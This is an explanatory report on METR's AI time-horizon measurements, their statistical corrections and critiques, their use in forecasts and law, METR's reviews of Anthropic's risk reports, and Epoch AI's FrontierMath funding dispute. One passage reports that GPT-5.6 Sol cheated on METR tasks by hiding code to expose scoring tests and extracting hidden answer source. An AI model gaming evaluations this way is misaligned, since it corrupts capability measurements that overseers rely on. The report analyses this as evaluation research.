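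An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued instead that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and expected the slowdown once this training took up a large share of compute spending. When METR updated its chart in November 2026, there was no clear slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a new doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year.

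### METR's correction and reanalysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It published an explanation later that month, along with tests of several other choices in its analysis.

The mistake involved regularisation, a technique that discourages a statistical model from choosing extreme values. METR's software was maximising:

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

The second term penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For a strong model, most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the error tended to make the 50% horizon too short. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

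METR fixed this by raising the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January doubling times in the table above predate it, so they are probably slightly too short. But a 20% fall is about a third of one doubling, and the horizon doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

METR then looked for defensible choices that would have given different results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and therefore the fewest tasks beyond its limit.

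The estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. These unexpected failures strongly influence the fit and flatten the whole curve. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it was credited with more successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

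METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard curve, including curves that allow for occasional careless failures, rolling averages, and a single slope for all models. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR also tested how well the methods predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit. The single slope did best, which suggests that the data are too limited to estimate each model's slope well. Several methods, including the standard curve, came next with similar results.

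Another choice was whether to include tasks that AI developers could have seen. METR has published about 15% of the suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This could mean that the model had trained on the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR's preferred explanation is that the model is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Four RE-Bench tasks and one HCAST task accounted for almost all the improvement between the two models on public tasks. Even if Anthropic's account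 is right, a few tasks can add nearly five hours to the estimated time horizon.

The last major problem was noise in the figures for how long each task takes a human. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

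To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more random noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is fragile because nobody can observe the noiseless data. In METR's simulations, the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check, capping task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

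The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the choices matter together:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so METR's headline figure for Opus 4.6 is probably too high. METR notes that the results generally stay within its confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is a weak test. METR still considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty. With only about 230 tasks, the estimate depends heavily on which kinds happen to be common at a given length.

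### Disputes over the human times

Critics also question whether METR's professionals are a fair standard for human work, because they start each task without the knowledge of the code and project that employees already have. METR agrees that its times are probably longer than experts would need for equivalent work in their own jobs. Naam says the gap could be as much as tenfold, in which case a task that takes a METR contractor 12 hours might take an insider 72 minutes.

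METR replies that readers should think of the horizon as based on the time a new employee or freelancer would need. That is a reasonable definition, since the AI also starts without an experienced employee's context, but it means a horizon isn't directly comparable to the hours an experienced employee would spend on a task.

The human times may also be too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if five people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time ignores the other four. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which raised models' horizons by 28–47%.

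METR's author had already explained that METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. He accepted that counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours would increase the measured lengths. The size of the correction therefore depends on why people failed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a new blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

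Another argument that horizons are too low comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark with much longer tasks, but its results are compatible with METR's measurements. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which agents completed some MirrorCode coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. The longest horizon METR had measured at the time was about 12 hours. If the example curve for Opus 4.6 continued beyond the range of the suite, the model would have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes people two working weeks. Coding tasks with an existing program to copy may also be easier for a model than other work of the same length.

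Errors in human completion times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves, because a constant error leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

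An error that affects only long tasks could still distort the trend, because the newest models' horizon estimates depend most on those tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern, since few long tasks have measured human completion times. If the latest model's true horizon were half the reported one, a trend that appeared to contain six and a half doublings would contain only five and a half, and the true doubling time would be about 18% longer.

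ErnestScribbler raised a related concern that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the measured trend would be too slow. This can't be tested with the available data, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### When models outgrow the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 soon became too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), published a month after the suite's release, described it as nearly saturated. The example curve for Opus 4.6 gives the model a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, but the suite has no tasks that long, so METR could not observe the lower part of the curve.

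In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could complete many of METR's hardest tasks, but weak evidence of how much better it was than Opus 4.6.

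In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite, and cheating made the result even harder to interpret. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

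An evaluator could count an attempt that involved cheating as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving it out may remove mostly hard tasks, because models may be more likely to cheat on those. METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A single number with an ordinary confidence interval would therefore have hidden the main uncertainty. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat.

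In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks chosen to study AI research ability. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few demanding tasks can show whether a model has a particular skill, but they are not enough to fit a curve of success rate against task length.

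METR revisited its time horizon measurements on 20 November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week.

The new results roughly match the earlier trend. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September, when OpenAI released Astra, takes about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task suites. The new suite may also share the old one's reliance on estimated task lengths. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Paying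 several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so measured human times are likely to become rarer as horizons grow.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR writes that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program cannot score. But researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart on social media, often implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

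METR's time horizons depend heavily on the type of work. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks. In follow-up work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

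METR's selection of tasks may also be biased. It mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, so it may overlook kinds of work on which progress is slow. AI companies can also use almost any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. According to METR's author, making such tasks realistic enough to avoid overstating the models' abilities would require METR to build better training environments than the companies do, which is hard.

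Naam makes the strongest version of this criticism, using data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR-style estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the gap includes any error in that rule as well as any difference between benchmarks and real work.

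METR's formula makes it possible to look at OpenAI's data in another way. Besides the success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reported that agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two ranges (on a logarithmic scale) gives these rough horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
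|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam bases his claim of slow progress on the 80% figure. Both trends could be right if agents were improving quickly on hard tasks while still failing many easy ones. But the calculation uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any of the tasks used to estimate them, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons.

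The difference in level is clearer, since a working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 50% horizon in this calculation. If OpenAI's time estimates assume researchers who know its systems well, that could explain much of the gap, because insiders may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Messier work could explain some of the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, so a single horizon leaves out large differences between types of task, even within one company.

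In its November update, METR began to address the criticism by adding tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change and was not surprised by the failures, according to Newsroom America. These tasks are closer to the decisions that researchers make, but the results depend partly on the opinions of METR's own staff, so they are harder for another group to reproduce than results a program marks as pass or fail.

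## Who uses this work, and for what?

Forecasters use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will take over programming and AI research. Governments consult METR and Epoch AI, and some laws now depend on training compute, which Epoch AI estimates. AI companies let METR review their claims about risk, and METR has found some of them poorly supported.

### Forecasts and research priorities

The AI Futures Project's timelines model takes METR's horizons as an input. It starts from the horizons of recent models, projects how quickly they will lengthen, and estimates when they will be long enough for AI to do a company's programming. The full model also simulates how AI speeds up the research that lengthens the horizons. Without that feedback, and with a steady doubling time, the calculation is short:

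time remaining = D × log₂(H / h)

Here *h* is the current horizon, *D* is the doubling time, and *H* is the horizon that AI would need. Suppose *h* is 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026), *D* is four months, and *H* is 2,000 hours, or one working year. With these illustrative values, which are not the AI Futures Project's own inputs, the horizon must double 7.4 times, which takes about 30 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

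| Assumption | AI reaches the required horizon |
|---|---|
| Starting case | mid-2028 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5 h 20 min, METR's lowest adjusted figure | late 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | late 2027 |
| The required horizon is one working month (167 hours) | first half of 2027 |
| The doubling time is 196 days, METR's figure since 2019 | early 2030 |

Cutting the starting horizon by more than half delays the result by only about five months. Changing the required horizon from a year to a month moves the result by more than a year, and the forecaster has to choose the required horizon because METR does not measure it.

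People often overlook that choice. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes many readers for taking METR's 2025 study as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. The study provided *h* and *D*, but those readers supplied *H* themselves and assumed that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs.

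Dates like these matter to safety researchers because research takes time. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 has little reason to start a ten-year programme of theory and good reason to work on monitoring the models that companies already use, while someone who expects it in 2045 might sensibly choose the theory instead. METR's priorities follow the first line of thought. It argues that the world needs early warnings because events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious, and it has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Researchers may also choose a project because it would be useful on either timeline, or because they are good at that kind of work.

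### Governments and other clients

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for more than 30 governments, reported to policymakers that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is close to METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was more than two hours. The more demanding 80% standard is better for deciding what AI can be trusted to do, though METR's reanalysis showed that the 80% figure is also sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve.

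Officials also hire the groups directly. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. Under the contract, METR advises on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. It also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI lists technical consultations for the European AI Office in 2026 and earlier ones for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

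These contracts show that officials want the expertise, but not which figures changed which decisions. Some of that evidence may never become public, because Epoch AI prefers to publish its work but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

Epoch AI's other clients include people making large investments based on AI trends. It wrote a report with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, on the power demand of AI training, and studied trends in reinforcement learning for the investment firm Sequoia. An error in a growth rate could therefore affect plans for power stations or a fund's portfolio, as well as an argument about AI risk.

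### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

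California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above this threshold must publish certain safety information, and those with annual revenue over $500 million have further duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

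Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But compute measures the effort put into a model and doesn't directly measure what the model can do. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable.

Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea of how many models each threshold would catch. Its mid-2025 count of 33 models, with 22 more possible, refers to the European threshold. The difference between the two thresholds is easiest to see in individual models:

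| Model | Epoch AI's estimate or the developer's figure (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2.5 | about 1.0 × 10²⁵ | too close to tell | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | probably | probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | yes | uncertain |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

It is uncertain whether GPT-4.5 exceeds the American threshold, because the higher estimate implied by its training cost would put it above. Grok-3's classification would stay the same even if its estimate were off by a factor of three.

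The counts are most useful to lawmakers deciding where to put a threshold or whether to move it. As an example of the help it can offer, Epoch AI says it might estimate how many developers a rule would affect and point out that keeping the number small would require raising the threshold, but it would not recommend raising it. Lawmakers can use the growth rate to estimate how soon they would face the question again. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 5). Raising the European threshold tenfold to match the American one would therefore offset less than a year and a half of growth.

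The estimates are much weaker evidence of whether the law applies to a particular model. The developer knows the true figure and is required to report it. An outside estimate might alert a regulator to a developer that has not reported, but an estimate whose range spans the threshold cannot show whether the model is above it.

Epoch AI also measures training compute slightly differently from the AI Act. The Act's total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, while Epoch AI's main figure covers the final training run and can leave both out. Counts based on Epoch AI's database may therefore miss some models that would fall under the law, and the gap could widen as developers use a larger share of their compute after pre-training.

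### METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report

Some AI companies have policies that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. METR prototyped this kind of policy and now reviews some of the evidence companies offer under it. METR's *Featured Research* dates its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research to 8 May 2026, after two earlier reviews of the company's reports on sabotage by AI.

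Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to automating AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early sign of automation in other sciences.
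3. The risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer support the first step. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

METR had access to information that the public did not. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with respondents, some results from monitoring for any speedup in research, and an internal review of the report. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

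METR found that the survey could not support a claim of very low risk. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered respondents who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen that answer, Anthropic could not have told whether the risk was negligible or substantial.

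Five respondents at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, though it had only summaries of them. It also thought the survey's wording might encourage low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

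A larger and better-worded survey might still have misled Anthropic, because people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. METR had learned this from a randomised trial in 2025, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic gave no evidence that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in biology or cybersecurity. It also focused on ruling out full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same risks, if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction. This last objection is the most serious because it would hold even if every respondent had been right about Opus 4.6.

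METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Any weakness in METR's own measurements, which include early results from the MirrorCode coding benchmark, would therefore weaken its support for Anthropic's conclusion.

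Anthropic responded during the review, and METR wrote a second version that assumed Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Those changes would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey stronger. METR kept its main objections and recommended allowing answers as low as 1%, asking more people, and tracking measures such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms.

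### From automation to acceleration

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, addressed the possibility that AI might speed up research without fully automating it, which METR had accused the company of missing. It is unclear whether METR's review caused the change, since the company had its own reasons to track its progress.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which gave different impressions. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

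The public wording was defensible on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a much smaller number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR found this problem only because it could read the private version; checking a company's arithmetic would not have revealed it.

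METR's October 2026 assessment went further by examining how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and records of code. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

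Most of the team supported METR's judgement that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that the confidence interval for the benchmark estimate of 1.9 covered only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark data alone are compatible with a small acceleration or a very large one.

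The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. The remaining candidates include better algorithms, more staff, better data and AI assistance. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so the 80% figure is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

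In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, for much the same reasons that it had distrusted the February survey. But even if the answers were accurate, they would not contradict a doubling in the overall rate. Suppose that AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged:

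overall speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

The remaining 45% might include waiting for a training run, which takes just as long however quickly someone wrote the code.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no significant ones likely to stop progress within the next year. It admitted that its view of them had changed several times as it received more information. The public can't evaluate this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

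METR's assessment became part of an argument about whether Anthropic had reached a limit it had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, METR was more cautious about the company's early-warning threshold, calling a crossing only plausible. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

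### When several forecasts share one source

METR's figure of 1.9 traces back to work by Epoch AI. Anthropic made its own version, AECI, of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* and used it to track its models. Outside forecasters then used Anthropic's numbers.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, analysed the jump in scores when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Anthropic had estimated how much faster its scores rose after a chosen breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Both estimates use the same index and differ mainly in the choice of breakpoint. The larger one also depends heavily on a single model.

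METR's November estimate of 1.9 is very close to the earlier 1.86. METR had added newer, unreleased models, so the result is evidence that the jump was not a one-off. But it doesn't independently confirm the acceleration, because both estimates use Anthropic's version of the index and many of the same older models. If the index overstates progress on easily graded tasks, or if Anthropic's early scores were too low, both figures are too high.

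The blogger thezvi then cited the 1.9 figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and described progress as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He added that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away, and that METR's report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who had extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, which he described as "lining up with other methods".

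This agreement is weaker than it looks because Anthropic produced both Todd's data and the benchmark scores, though the two measure different things. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also relied on Anthropic, starting from its statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagreed with. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true figure could be much lower, and the later steps of the calculation could not correct the error.

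After a measurement has been passed along several times, little of the original may remain. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints a German translation of METR's summary under a comment by an editor, Patrick Wood. Wood maintains his own "multiplier" for AI capability, which he had said was doubling every 3.1 months. After METR's report he shortened this to 3.0 months, and he remarked that the word "acceleration" appears 153 times in the report. METR did not estimate a doubling time of 3.0 months for anything in that report. Someone who saw Wood's figure beside METR's might count two sources when there was only one, plus Wood's adjustment.

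A little arithmetic shows how much shared data can limit the value of extra forecasts. Suppose that each forecast's error has two parts, one from a common dataset and one from the forecaster's own choices, and that each part typically amounts to six months. For the average of *n* forecasts:

typical error = √(6² + 6²/n) months

| Number of forecasts | Sharing a dataset | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|
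| 1 | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 6.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 | 6.3 months | 2.7 months |

Combining forecasts from the same dataset partly cancels the forecasters' individual errors but leaves the error they share. Even a thousand such forecasts combined would typically be off by about six months. They would also agree more closely than independent forecasts, so a reader who judged their accuracy by their agreement would be too confident.

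Sharing data also has advantages. When everyone uses METR's horizons, critics know which data to check, and METR's correction in March let other forecasters update the same input. But agreement among forecasts can mislead readers who don't trace where the numbers came from. For claims about Anthropic, a better check would use another company's records or a test that outsiders designed and ran. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks come closer to this because they involve different models and different work, but here too the company that publishes the results stands to benefit from them.

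## Who pays for the work, and who controls publication?

Epoch AI sells research and testing to AI companies. METR refuses their money but depends on them for access. Either arrangement, or dependence on a few large donors, can influence what a group studies and publishes.

### The FrontierMath affair

The best-known dispute over industry funding concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or disclose OpenAI's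 involvement.

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI, but it received permission only later, before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

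Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI for its support in a footnote to a new version of its paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to solutions. After critics raised this in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised, and Epoch AI published the terms.

Epoch AI gave two accounts of what the contract forbade. Besiroglu wrote that it specifically prevented Epoch AI from revealing either who paid for the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of the data. The Decoder reported that he also said Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. In its formal statement, Epoch AI wrote that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's role publicly.

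Both accounts could be accurate if the contract let Epoch AI mention "an AI company" to contributors but not name OpenAI. They still place the blame differently. In Besiroglu's account, OpenAI's terms were a major reason the mathematicians were uninformed. In the formal account, Epoch AI could have told all of them that an AI company was paying but failed to. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave an account closer to the formal one in June 2025, when he wrote that Epoch AI had made the mistake of disclosing the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

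Some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, because a hard benchmark helps a developer see which of its training methods work. The secrecy also weakened confidence in o3's score. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI was still preparing those problems, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the record when the company announced it.

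### What the holdout set protects against

A holdout set is a group of benchmark problems whose solutions AI developers do not have. FrontierMath's holdout set contains 50 of its 300 problems. OpenAI receives those 50 questions but not their solutions.

If a model had memorised solutions to the other 250 problems, it should do much better on those than on the holdout set. The same comparison could also reveal a score that was partly luck. If OpenAI tested many versions of a model on the 250 problems and announced only the best result, that result would probably be too high, and the chosen version would tend to do worse on the holdout set.

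With only 50 problems, the comparison can detect large differences but not small ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of problems the model can solve and *n* is the number of problems in the test. For a model that can solve 25% of the problems, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on 50 problems and just under 3 on 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A score of 45% on the problems with known solutions and 25% on the holdout set would be strong evidence that something was wrong, while scores of 32% and 25% would not. The comparison assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard.

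A company can still work out the solutions withheld in a holdout set like this one. OpenAI has the 50 questions and could, in principle, pay mathematicians to answer them, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

The holdout set also leaves access unequal. OpenAI could use the other 250 problems during development to find out which changes improve a model's mathematics. Any real improvement on this kind of problem would raise the model's holdout score too, and that score would be genuine, but OpenAI's competitors would not have had the same help. The holdout set therefore does more to protect the accuracy of OpenAI's score than the fairness of comparisons between companies.

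Sevilla accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing them or by offering any company access for a fee. He also promised to tell all contributors who was funding a benchmark and to name the funders when releasing it.

OpenAI remains a client of Epoch AI, whose *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported that collection's pilot.

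### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Most of Epoch AI's donated money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Adding up the donations on the funding page gives these totals:

| Donor | Total since 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 | 2.5% |
| Five other donors | $965,000 | 1.9% |
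| **All listed amounts** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

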